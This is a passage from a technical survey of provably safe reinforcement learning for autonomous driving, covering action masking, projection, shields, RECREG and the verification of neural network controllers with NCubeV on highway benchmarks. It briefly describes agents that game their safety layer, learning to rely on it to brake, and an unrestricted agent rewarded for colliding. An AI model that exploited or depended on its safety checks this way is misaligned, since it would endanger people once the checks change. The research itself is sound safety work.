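$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

If a network gives accelerating a probability of 60 percent, coasting 30 percent and braking 10 percent, and the monitor rules out accelerating, the agent coasts with probability 75 percent and brakes with probability 25 percent. A Q-learner with a mask also takes the maximum in its update over only the verified actions $a'$, so its estimate of a state's value never depends on an action it could not take there.

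To compare the methods on the straight road, let the car choose any acceleration from −5 to +2 metres per second squared. Hunt and colleagues give an envelope for this case. Without measurement error, acceleration $a$ passes if

$$2B(o-p)>v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2vT),$$

which is the earlier one-cycle test with $a$ in place of the fixed acceleration. At 52 metres and 20 metres per second, this becomes $520>400+(a+5)(0.25a+20)$, so any acceleration up to about +0.93 is safe. Suppose the agent proposes +2:

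| Method | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s | Gap after 0.5 s | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −5 | 17.5 m/s | 42.6 m | 12 m |
| Projection | just under +0.93 | 20.5 m/s | 41.9 m | almost none |
| Masking, if the agent coasts | 0 | 20 m/s | 42 m | 2 m |

Masking would equally allow the agent to brake or to accelerate gently, as long as it stayed below +0.93.

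Projection stays closest to the action the agent proposed, but it uses up nearly all the room the car has, so at the next decision the car must brake almost as hard as it can. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where projecting an action onto the edge of the verified set often left a small set at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row shrank it quickly. Small numerical errors then sometimes left the solver without a solution. They suggest projecting to a point inside the set, at a learned distance from the edge.

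The choice of method also affects what the agent explores. If an untrained agent proposes accelerations uniformly between −5 and +2, about 15 percent of its proposals exceed the limit, and projection changes them all to +0.93. Replacement by full braking turns them all into emergency stops. Random replacement spreads them over the whole verified range, so the agent explores more but makes less use of what it has learned.

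### What each method needs to compute

Replacement can manage with a single verified action. Masking over a list requires a check of every action on it, which is easy for three actions and impossible for infinitely many, so a continuous mask needs a description of the whole verified range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first such mask. It stretches or squeezes the full range of actions onto the verified one:

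$$\tilde a=(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\varphi}_{\max}-a^{\varphi}_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+a^{\varphi}_{\min},$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the ends of the full range and the superscript $\varphi$ marks the ends of the verified one. For the car at 52 metres, it maps −5 to −5 and +2 to +0.93. An intention to coast becomes gentle braking at 0.76, even though coasting is safe.

With several controls, such as steering and acceleration together, the verified set may have any shape, but this mask can use only a box inside it. Krasowski and colleagues also require the box to have the same centre as the full set of actions. This requirement suits a quadrotor, which can correct equally in either direction, better than it suits a car approaching an obstacle. The car's full acceleration range, from −5 to +2, has its centre at −1.5. Once the upper limit of the verified range falls below −1.5,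 no range centred on −1.5 is safe, although the car can still brake.

Projection requires an optimisation that always has a solution. Its constraint can use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger, to forbid actions that would reduce this measure too fast. Alternatively, the optimisation can search for a sequence of actions that begins close to the agent's proposal and ends in a set where the system can stay safe. If the search fails, the system continues the previous sequence, much as Pek and Althoff's car continues its stored fail-safe trajectory. Barrier functions are difficult to find for moving obstacles, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to include such obstacles in the search without losing the guarantee.

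Reachable sets can avoid some of these problems. Kochdumper and colleagues (2023), whose work the survey describes, used them to project actions for nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances. They tested the method in simulated highway driving and on a small physical race car.

### The best policy that remains available

A safety layer might keep the agent from finding a good policy, even when a good and safe one exists. Hunt and colleagues prove that replacement does not rule out any such policy. They treat the safety layer as part of the environment. If the agent proposes a verified action, the altered environment behaves as before. If it proposes an unverified one, the result is that of a random verified action:

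$$T'(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal A_\varphi(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A_\varphi(s)}T(s,a',s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. They change the reward in the same way.

A policy that proposes only verified actions earns the same reward in both environments, because the safety layer never intervenes. Each policy in the altered environment also behaves like a safe policy in the original, one that spreads the probability of every unverified action evenly over the verified ones. The best policy in the altered environment is therefore as good as the best safe policy in the original.

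"Safe" here means that the monitor approves every action. If the monitor rejects a harmless action because of a worst-case assumption, the theorem does not make that action available to the agent. The theorem also describes the best possible result of learning, not how soon the agent reaches it. The cruise-control policy fell behind from 12,375 starting states, which shows how large the difference between the best possible result and the learned one can be.

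Hunt and colleagues trained their agents directly on images. For the safety layer, they trained a separate detector to locate the objects that matter for safety, using artificial scenes made from one picture of each object and one background. The envelope allows for a bounded detection error by subtracting the maximum error from the measured gap. If the detector can misplace the car and the obstacle by half a metre each, the gap may be up to a metre shorter than measured, and the limit at 52 metres falls from +0.93 to +0.47.

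Their agents entered no unsafe state in any of four simulated environments, one of which was a simple cruise control. In another, hitting an obstacle removed it and scattered new objects that earned a reward when collected, so an unrestricted agent could earn more by colliding. The restricted agent could collect only the reward available without collisions. The environments were visually simple, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that no method can yet verify a bound on a detector's errors. A detector that misses a vehicle altogether violates the assumption that errors are bounded, whatever margin the engineer has chosen.

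### What the agent should record

When a safety layer changes an action, the agent's proposal and the car's behaviour no longer match. Suppose the agent at 52 metres proposed +2, the layer braked at 5, and the step earned a reward of −1. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record this:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2 | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | +2 | −1 minus a penalty |
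| Executed action | −5 | −1 |
| Both | +2, and separately −5 | With the penalty for +2, without it for −5 |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) recommends tying the reward to the action that the layer executed. Here that action is braking, which produced the reward. This suits learners such as Q-learning, which can use data from any source, but it suits algorithms such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) badly. PPO assumes that its current policy produced the actions it learns from, and a policy that keeps proposing +2 would rarely have produced −5.

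Recording the executed actions instead of the agent's proposals can badly hurt performance, as the pendulum task in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark shows. With projection, a PPO agent that recorded its proposals ended with an average reward of −0.06 and needed no interventions. When it recorded the executed actions, the average reward was −1.14 and the safety layer changed 76 percent of its actions.

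If the agent records only the actions it proposes, it learns what happens when it proposes +2 with the safety layer in place. It may learn that proposing +2 near an obstacle is an effective way to brake. This is harmless while the layer is running, but if a developer removes the layer after training, the car would accelerate towards obstacles. Penalising each intervention discourages the agent from depending on the layer, but too large a penalty could teach it to avoid any situation in which the layer might intervene, which in traffic could mean never turning.

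Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object to recording proposals alone when the layer is itself still learning. An imperfect layer sometimes lets a profitable but unsafe action through, and the agent may then keep proposing it. Their learner assigns every rejected action a value of zero:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow 0\quad\text{if the safety layer rejects } a \text{ in } s.$$

This works under the assumption that rewards are never negative, so no action can be worth less than zero. If the reward instead subtracts a little for every second of waiting at a junction, a value of zero could make a rejected action look better than waiting, and a designer would have to shift the rewards upwards first. The case against recording proposals is weaker with a proven layer, because it lets no unsafe actions through as long as its model holds.

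### A benchmark with a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All three methods used the same verified set of safe states, so differences in the results came from how each method changed the actions.

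None of the restricted agents violated a safety constraint during or after training. The three methods ended with similar rewards on the pendulum but differed more clearly on the quadrotor. The table gives results after training for PPO and for TD3, which can reuse old data. Rewards closer to zero are better. The restricted agents recorded the actions they proposed, without a penalty.

| Method | TD3: reward | TD3: actions changed | PPO: reward | PPO: actions changed |
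|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | −0.90 | – | −0.86 | – |
| Random replacement | −0.19 | 12% | −0.39 | 23% |
| Projection | −0.25 | 26% | −0.31 | 47% |
| Masking | −0.16 | – | −0.43 | – |

Without a safety layer, the violation rate was 95 percent for TD3 and 94 percent for PPO. Averaged over all five algorithms, random replacement earned the highest reward of the three methods, but masking was the best method for TD3 and the worst for PPO. The PPO results varied between runs by up to 0.1, about as much as the methods differed from each other.

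Penalising interventions raised the average reward for both replacement and projection, and agents with the penalty did better on average than unrestricted ones. With PPO and random replacement, the reward rose from −0.39 to −0.28 and the share of changed actions fell from 23 to 10 percent. With TD3, the reward did not improve, going from −0.19 to −0.21.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions, because it is simple and performed well, and masking when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or optimisation. The evidence they survey is less clear for driving. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that agents learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang (2022) found that a driving agent with masking reached its goal less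 often than one with projection, perhaps because the masked agent had only three actions.

The benchmark also differs from driving in a way that flatters all three methods. A quadrotor that hovers at its target is both safe and successful, so a safety layer that keeps it near the target helps it do its job. In cruise control, a car can be perfectly safe by dropping far behind. High rewards on the quadrotor therefore say little about whether a restricted car would complete a left turn. (Trials in recorded and simulated road traffic come later.)

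### Safety rules that refer to time

Whether the envelope for the straight road permits an action depends on the current position and speed. Some traffic rules also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a car might have to wait at a stop line until the junction has been clear for two seconds. Temporal logic can express such rules, with operators for "always", "next" and "until".

A program can translate a temporal rule into an automaton, a small state machine that stores only the history needed to detect a violation. If the car makes a decision every half-second, the automaton for the stop line counts consecutive checks that find the junction clear. The program then combines this count with the state of the traffic. Each combined state shows whether the car may go.

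To find the permitted actions, it solves a safety game between the agent and its surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Mark every state that violates the rule.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the surroundings have a reply that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the previous step until it adds no more states.

The agent can stay safe forever from any unmarked state, and the safety layer permits every action certain to lead to another unmarked state. On the straight road, the unmarked states would be those in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance, so solving the game produces the same invariant that the engineer must supply to KeYmaera X.

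A pre-shield built this way is a form of masking, because it gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. In an early system published by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, the agent ranks several actions and the post-shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the post-shield picks a safe action at random.

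The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, but each added variable multiplies the number of states. Suppose a program describes a left turn by the position and speed of the turning car and of one oncoming car, with 100 values for each. That gives 100 million states, and a second oncoming car raises the number to a trillion. The best current tools handle billions. A theorem prover avoids this growth because it reasons about formulas instead of listing states, but it needs more expert help.

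Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated how a pre-shield affects learning with a simulated delivery drone on a small grid. In one task, a second drone tried to cause a collision. The agent with a pre-shield never collided and learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time the unrestricted agent needed. The unrestricted agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and earned a similar reward.

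A second task shows that a hard guarantee can reduce performance. Wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5 percent, and a narrow path between buildings leads to the target. A pre-shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour. Other versions allowed an action if the drone could then keep its risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to at most 3 or 5 percent. Agents with these versions used the narrow path, learned faster and collected more reward than both the agent with no allowed risk and the unrestricted agent. But some of them crashed during training, and a 3 percent risk over 20 steps would be far too high for a car.

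The same technique can protect part of the objective. A bounded goal, such as "never let the gap to the lead car exceed 100 metres", counts as a safety rule because the car can violate it at a single moment. If the cruise-control model had included such a rule, a follower that lost the lead car would have violated its safety constraint, but the proof would have needed a limit on how fast the lead car can pull away. For open-ended goals, such as eventually completing a turn, a shield can only block actions that put the goal out of reach, and the agent must still choose to pursue it.

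### Learning without a known model

All the guarantees so far rely on a model written down in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli study which guarantees remain when the agent has to learn how its surroundings behave. Their method, RECREG, jointly trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy solely to avoid violating the safety rule. The safety layer executes the task policy's action if, with the backup policy in control from the next step onwards, the risk of ever violating the rule is below a limit $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

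The limits for all the steps add up to at most a total $\varepsilon$, and the resulting guarantee is

$$P(\text{the system never violates the rule})\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

The backup policy must already meet this bound from the starting state. If a ten-minute drive involves ten decisions a second and the total risk may be at most 1 percent, dividing that risk evenly leaves less than two in a million for each action.

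The strength of the guarantee depends on what information the agent has. If it has the exact probability of every outcome, the bound holds from the first step of training. Even then, the guarantee is weaker than Fulton and Platzer's theorem, which allows no violations within the model. In tests with known probabilities, RECREG met its target in three of four small environments. In the fourth, it stayed safe in 95.1 percent of runs against a target of 96 percent, a shortfall within the measurement error.

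If the agent has to estimate the probabilities by counting outcomes, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of visits to each pair of state and action grows as

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2|S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which a violation would show, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the estimate is wrong. For a small model with 10,000 states, 3 actions, a horizon of 20 steps, and 1 percent for both $\varepsilon'$ and $\delta$, the expression comes to about 600 billion visits per pair, before any constant factor. The agent would also have to try the dangerous actions. On the straight road, it would have to accelerate at 52 metres, and at every shorter distance, before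 the theorem promised to stop it from doing so.

RECREG did far better in practice than this bound suggests. It reached the desired safety probability in almost all of its test environments, which include grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man. It fell short mainly in the larger ones. Another variant learns the risk of each action directly, without estimating probabilities, but its guarantee holds only once learning converges.

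For problems too large for a table, Goodall and Belardinelli combine the method with a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next. They tested this version on a submarine video game and on simulated robots that saw only images. It kept violations low but did not eliminate them, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

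## Proving a trained driving network safe

A safety layer checks a network's actions one at a time as the car drives. Engineers can instead analyse the trained network before the car drives and prove that it never chooses an action the layer would reject. The car could then use the network without a layer. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method for this, and NCubeV, a tool that does the analysis.

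### One condition for every state

VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope with a finished safety proof. The proof supplies the invariant, and ModelPlex derives the controller monitor. The network $g$ must then satisfy

$$\text{invariant}(x)\ \rightarrow\ \text{monitor}(x,g(x))\qquad\text{for every state }x.$$

On the straight road without disturbance, a network fails this test if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared when the car is 52 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, because the monitor requires at least 54.35 metres. The network's action at 30 metres and the same speed doesn't matter, because the stopping distance is 40 metres and a car that stays within the envelope never reaches that state.

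If the condition holds, the car is safe by the same induction that proves a learner safe under Justified Speculative Control. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, even though the verifier only checks single decisions. It does not cover liveness, so a network that only braked would also pass.

Most other tools that analyse a network together with a vehicle work through successive time steps, so their approximation errors build up and their guarantees end after a fixed time. Teuber and colleagues tried four of these tools on a cruise-control network, starting from 0.009 percent of the possible states. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to establish safety for a tenth of a second. NCubeV analysed a retrained version of the network over the full range of states in 124 seconds.

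### Curved limits and linear verifiers

The networks in these studies consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and within each one its output is a linear function of the input. Ordinary network verifiers rely on this to check linear conditions such as "if the gap is under 30 metres and the speed is over 20, the output must be negative". But stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a curve. The monitor also combines many conditions with "and" and "or", while ordinary verifiers accept only a fixed arrangement of them.

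NCubeV gets round both problems in three steps:

1. It encloses each curve between straight segments.
2. It divides the states into regions with linear boundaries and passes each region to an ordinary verifier.
3. Wherever that verifier finds a possible violation, NCubeV checks the original curved condition with an exact solver. The network is linear in that region, so the solver doesn't have to handle the whole network.

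The exact check removes false alarms. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second. A straight line between those points gives 25 metres at 15 metres per second, but the true distance is 22.5 metres. A verifier that used only the line would reject a safe action that leaves 24 metres.

For a ReLU network, NCubeV finds a violation if and only if one exists within the given range of states, and it can list every region that contains one. None of six general-purpose solvers could answer the cruise-control question within 12 hours when Teuber and colleagues gave them the whole network at once.

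### Finding and repairing unsafe actions

The cruise-control network had 256 ReLU units and followed a car driving at constant speed. The network chose unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues then retrained it, starting about 13 percent of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, NCubeV proved the network safe except when the cars were almost touching, at gaps below 0.08 on a scale up to 100. An emergency-braking backup could cover those states.

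They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input range. The simulated gusts were uniformly random, so the sequences of gusts that would cause a crash almost never came up in testing.

### The model of two cars on a highway

In 2025 the ABZ conference on formal methods challenged participants to make a neural network drive safely on a simulated highway. Prebet and colleagues responded with a proof for two cars in a single lane. The network controls one car, and the other may accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit. The controlled car makes a decision at least once every $T$ seconds, and its braking power may vary but never falls below $b$. The other car can brake at up to $B$,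 where $B \ge b$.

To follow safely, the controlled car must be able to stop behind the point where the car in front would stop in an emergency. If it chooses acceleration $a$ and is still moving at the end of the control cycle, the condition is

$$x+\frac{v^2}{2b}+\left(\frac{a}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{aT^2}{2}+vT\right)+L\;<\;x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

where $x$ and $v$ are its position and speed, $x_f$ and $v_f$ are those of the car in front, and $L$ is the length of a car. As on the straight road, the term with the two large brackets allows for one control cycle before braking. It disappears when the car brakes at $b$ or harder. If gentler braking would stop the car within the cycle, the condition uses the stopping distance for that braking instead.

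Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with $b=4$, $B=5$ and $T=0.5$. The controlled car needs a bumper-to-bumper gap of more than 10 metres to be in a safe state, more than 20 metres to coast and more than 25.4 metres to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the chosen acceleration fails the condition, the model's controller brakes.

The invariant is the same condition with $T$ replaced by the time left until the next decision. Using this invariant, KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide, however long they drive, provided they start in a state where a collision is still avoidable. A symmetric proof covers a controlled car in front, which may have to accelerate to avoid being hit from behind. Prebet and colleagues applied only the proof for the following car to networks.

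### A network with a clean test record

The network in the challenge chooses among braking, coasting and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues trained one with two layers of 256 ReLU units, and it had no crashes in 1,000 drives in the simulator's ordinary traffic. NCubeV then searched the invariant for states in which the network's action fails the monitor. The search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 unsafe regions.

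An action that fails the monitor does not always lead to a crash, so the researchers ran simulations from states in these regions. The simulations produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every one. They produced 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

They also compared the network alone with two safety layers. The monitor replaced an unsafe action with a fallback, as VeriPhy does, and the shield let the network choose only among permitted actions, as in Justified Speculative Control. All 1,000 drives in each test started inside the invariant:

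| Car in front | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Ordinary traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency braking: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

With an emergency stop ahead, the unprotected network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. Adding either the monitor or the shield prevented all of these crashes and tripled the reward. In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 percent and the shield did not reduce it.

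Prebet and colleagues describe the layers as provably avoiding these crashes, but the proof covers only the model. The simulator differs from the model so much that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the monitor with a simpler check that the car was still inside the invariant, and even then had to widen the permitted speeds. The absence of crashes is therefore strong experimental evidence for the layers, but it does not follow from the theorem.

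### Training for emergencies

Next, Prebet and colleagues tried to train a network that would pass verification. They started 80 percent of the training drives inside the invariant and gave other cars a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control cycle. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier, and assumed that the car could always brake at its full 5 metres per second squared.

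The 32-unit network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a car that made emergency stops, a test the 512-unit network had almost always failed. But NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions in only 1.9 hours, this time with up to five cars on the road. Simulations from representative states in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

After a thousand drives without a crash, we can be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below 0.3 percent for starting states chosen in the same way. The drives provide little evidence about states that the test procedure rarely or never chooses. The researchers also reduced the number of cars on the simulated road to find enough starting states inside the invariant, so the drives did not reflect dense traffic. NCubeV covers every state in the specified range, however unlikely, and its result rules out a safety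 proof for this network. But we cannot infer the network's crash rate in traffic from the number of unsafe regions, because a region can be so small that the car would rarely enter it.

### Faults in the simulator

The networks learned unsafe behaviour partly because of highway-env, the simulator that the challenge supplied. Its other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and hardly ever brake hard. The 512-unit network therefore had little chance to learn about emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator starts its drives from only a small part of the possible states. The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, although the written specification allowed less.

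The networks supplied with the challenge had a more basic problem, because their "brake" command could make the car accelerate. The command lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second and its target was 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car sped up. The proof assumes that braking slows the car, so it did not apply to these networks. The researchers changed the simulator's settings so that each command set the acceleration directly, and trained their own networks.

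A third fault produced crashes that should be impossible in the model. In simulations from the 32-unit network's unsafe regions, the car sometimes crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start. This happened in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency braking. The cause was that the simulator calculates motion in short time steps and, in the simplest version of this method, treats the speed as constant during each one. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second should stop in 40 metres, but with ten steps a second it takes 41, and with a hundred it takes 40.1. The error adds less distance for a slower car in front, so the simulated gap shrinks too much. Shorter steps removed these spurious crashes, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained.

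Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training a safe controller. They treated the model as correct wherever it disagreed with the simulator, and the written specification supported that choice. They acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong.

### Other answers to the same challenge

Other teams corrected the network's actions at run time instead of verifying the network. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a safety layer that slows the car whenever it is closer than a calculated safe distance. The networks crashed in 210 of 400 drives without the layer and in 1 of 800 with it.

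The comparison exaggerates the layer's benefit, because 200 of the 210 crashes without it involved networks that the organisers had deliberately trained to crash. The ordinary networks crashed 10 times without the layer, always on the three-lane road. The single crash with the layer happened because the car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead. The vehicle ahead in its own lane was not among them until the car had overtaken a vehicle in another lane, and with one decision a second the car then reacted too late. Bombarda and colleagues observed no crashes in this setting when the car made two decisions a second.

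Bombarda and colleagues' results also show how much a safety rule can affect how far a car travels. On the single-lane road, an ordinary network covered 0.97 kilometres in 100 seconds without a safety layer. A rule that always assumed the highest possible speed and a stationary car ahead reduced this to 0.08 kilometres. A less strict rule, which used the actual speeds and also ordered the car to speed up when it had plenty of room, raised the distance to 1.44 kilometres. They used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations, to confirm that their layer gives the order to slow down when it should. This does not prove that the cars cannot collide. Avoiding a collision also depends on the car obeying the order, and the layer used the supplied speed commands, which did not always do what their names suggest.

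Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, ran a model checker while the car was driving. In each cycle, the network ranks its possible actions, and the checker tests them in that order, starting from the current traffic. The checker looks ahead only to the next cycle, which keeps the search fast. The car executes the first action for which the checker finds no violation. The team reports that the method prevented collisions with little loss of efficiency.

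Their safety rule requires the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, to stay at or above two seconds. A car 8 metres behind another satisfies this rule if both are driving at 20 metres per second, because the gap is not closing. But under the assumptions in the two-car example, the rear car needs a gap of more than 10 metres to avoid a collision if the car ahead makes an emergency stop. Without an invariant, a check that covers only the next cycle can approve an action that leaves the car with no safe action later.

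*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a simulated highway, with a shield that enforces a fixed distance of 20 metres. Computing the shield took 0.1 to 50 seconds, depending on the number of lanes and whether the car could change speed. A fixed distance does not suit every speed. With the braking limits from the two-car example, a car following another at 30 metres per second needs 22.5 metres even if it brakes immediately.

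### Larger networks and busier roads

In the worst case, each added ReLU unit doubles NCubeV's computing time. The largest networks in the 2024 study had 270 units and advised pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The highway study analysed 512 units, but for only two cars. All these networks take a few measured quantities as input, such as positions and speeds. A network that drives from camera images would have far more inputs, and engineers would have to express the invariant in terms of what the images show.

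Progress in ordinary verifiers can improve NCubeV, which uses one as a component. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams that tested their tools on 25 sets of problems, with common formats for networks and conditions. Other work addresses the curved conditions themselves. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) deals with networks that learn a barrier function, which could replace a hand-written invariant. Its method encloses the curved parts of the problem between linear bounds and can verify significantly larger networks than earlier tools that relied on exact solvers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) verifies a network together with a vehicle that has nonlinear dynamics, but its guarantee covers only a fixed number of time steps.

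Extending the highway proof to more traffic would require a richer model as well as a faster verifier. The proof covers one lane, so it does not apply to lane changes or left turns. The network receives information about up to three further cars, and the verification assumes that each is faster than the car behind it. Without this assumption, the car directly ahead might hit the next one and stop more abruptly than its brakes allow. The assumption excludes the common highway danger of the car ahead approaching the end of a queue.

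Neither highway network passed verification, so the study produced a detailed diagnosis but no certificate. The retrained cruise-control network came closest, but the car it followed never changed speed. In a single lane, where braking is an obvious fallback, a run-time monitor provides the same guarantee with far less computation, whatever the network's size. Prebet and colleagues see more need for advance verification where there is no obvious fallback. A car halfway across an oncoming lane may have no obvious fallback, because stopping there is not safe.

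## Learned manoeuvre choice on top of verified trajectories

A car halfway across an oncoming lane has a fallback if it planned one before entering the junction, such as accelerating until it is clear and then stopping. Whether the fallback works depends on where the other vehicles are at that moment, so it is hard to verify in advance. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) argues that to verify a driving policy beforehand, engineers would have to work out every traffic situation the car could meet, and start again after every change to the policy. A check at run time has to cover only the current situation.

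Some researchers therefore use a learned policy only to pick a manoeuvre, such as changing to the left lane, from a short list. The policy never controls the steering or brakes directly. A conventional planner turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, and a safety layer verifies the trajectory against every legal motion of other traffic, much as Pek and Althoff's layer does.

### One lane-change decision

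Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, built such a system for highways. The agent can change left, change right or continue in its lane. A fourth action hands the car to an adaptive cruise control that is provably safe for an unlimited time, and the car uses it only as a fallback. A decision goes as follows:

1. The safety layer predicts the area that each nearby vehicle could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
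2. It rules out manoeuvres that would take the car off the road.
3. For each remaining manoeuvre, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds with different final speeds and sideways positions. A lane change takes 2 seconds.
4. The layer adds an emergency stop to the end of each trajectory. The car never carries out this stop, which serves only to test whether the trajectory ends in an invariably safe state.
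5. A manoeuvre stays on the list if it has a trajectory that passes this test and avoids every predicted area.
6. The agent picks a manoeuvre from the list. If the list is empty, the cruise control takes over.

The layer uses action masking, so the agent can choose a lane change only after the layer has checked it. Once the lane change begins, the agent cannot choose another manoeuvre until it is complete.

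Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind a truck travelling at 25. In the left lane, a faster car is 40 metres behind and travelling at 35. Krasowski and colleagues calculate the safe distance between two vehicles with the same formula as Pek and Althoff, using maximum braking of 11.5 metres per second squared for both vehicles and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. If the faster car keeps its speed, it will be 30 metres behind when the lane change ends, and the safe distance will be 25.3 metres, so the lane change looks safe. But if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will be only 26 metres behind, and the safe distance will be 39.5 metres. The layer has to allow for any legal acceleration, so it removes the lane change from the list.

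Continuing at the same speed also fails. The car would cover 81 metres in 2.7 seconds. If the truck made an emergency stop, it would come to rest after 27 metres, and the car would have only 6 metres left to stop from 30 metres per second, when it needs 39 metres. The planner also tries slower trajectories, and if none passes, the cruise control takes over. By the formula, the cruise control needs a gap of only 21.6 metres, because it reacts to the truck's braking within a third of a second instead of finishing a 2.7-second plan first.

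The result depends on the assumed braking of 11.5 metres per second squared, which is greater than the acceleration of gravity. Many cars can't brake that hard even on a dry road. If both vehicles could brake at only 8 metres per second squared, the faster car would need 31.5 metres, and the lane change would be unsafe even if that car kept its speed.

### Highway driving on highD

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their agents on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. In each scenario, they removed one recorded vehicle, put the agent in its place and made the vehicle's final position the goal. A scenario lasts about 12.5 seconds. They compared a feed-forward network with an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier moments. The baseline agents had the same networks but no safety layer.

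| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| LSTM, safety layer | 0% | 87.5% |
| Feed-forward, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Feed-forward, safety layer | 0% | 75.4% |

Krasowski's project summary, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning*, describes this result as a 10 percent decrease in goal-reaching, to 87.5 percent. That matches the difference between the best agent without the layer, at 97.1 percent, and the best agent with it, which is 9.6 percentage points, or 9.9 percent of the original rate. However, those two agents use different networks. With the same network, adding the layer lowers the rate by 7.5 points for the LSTM and 21.7 points for the feed-forward network.

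Krasowski and colleagues also tested agents that had trained without the layer and used it only during the test. These agents reached the goal in 87 percent of scenarios and caused no collisions. For the feed-forward network, using the layer during the test therefore lowered the goal-reaching rate by about 10 percentage points, and training with it lowered the rate by about 12 more. Agents that had trained with the layer and then drove without it collided in 23 percent (LSTM) and 27 percent (feed-forward) of scenarios, because they had never experienced dangerous situations in training.

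For a developer who trains only in simulation, these results favour adding the layer after training. Training with the layer took a third as many steps, but each step took about 49 times as long, so training took 16 times as long overall. But an agent that learns on real roads needs the layer from the start.

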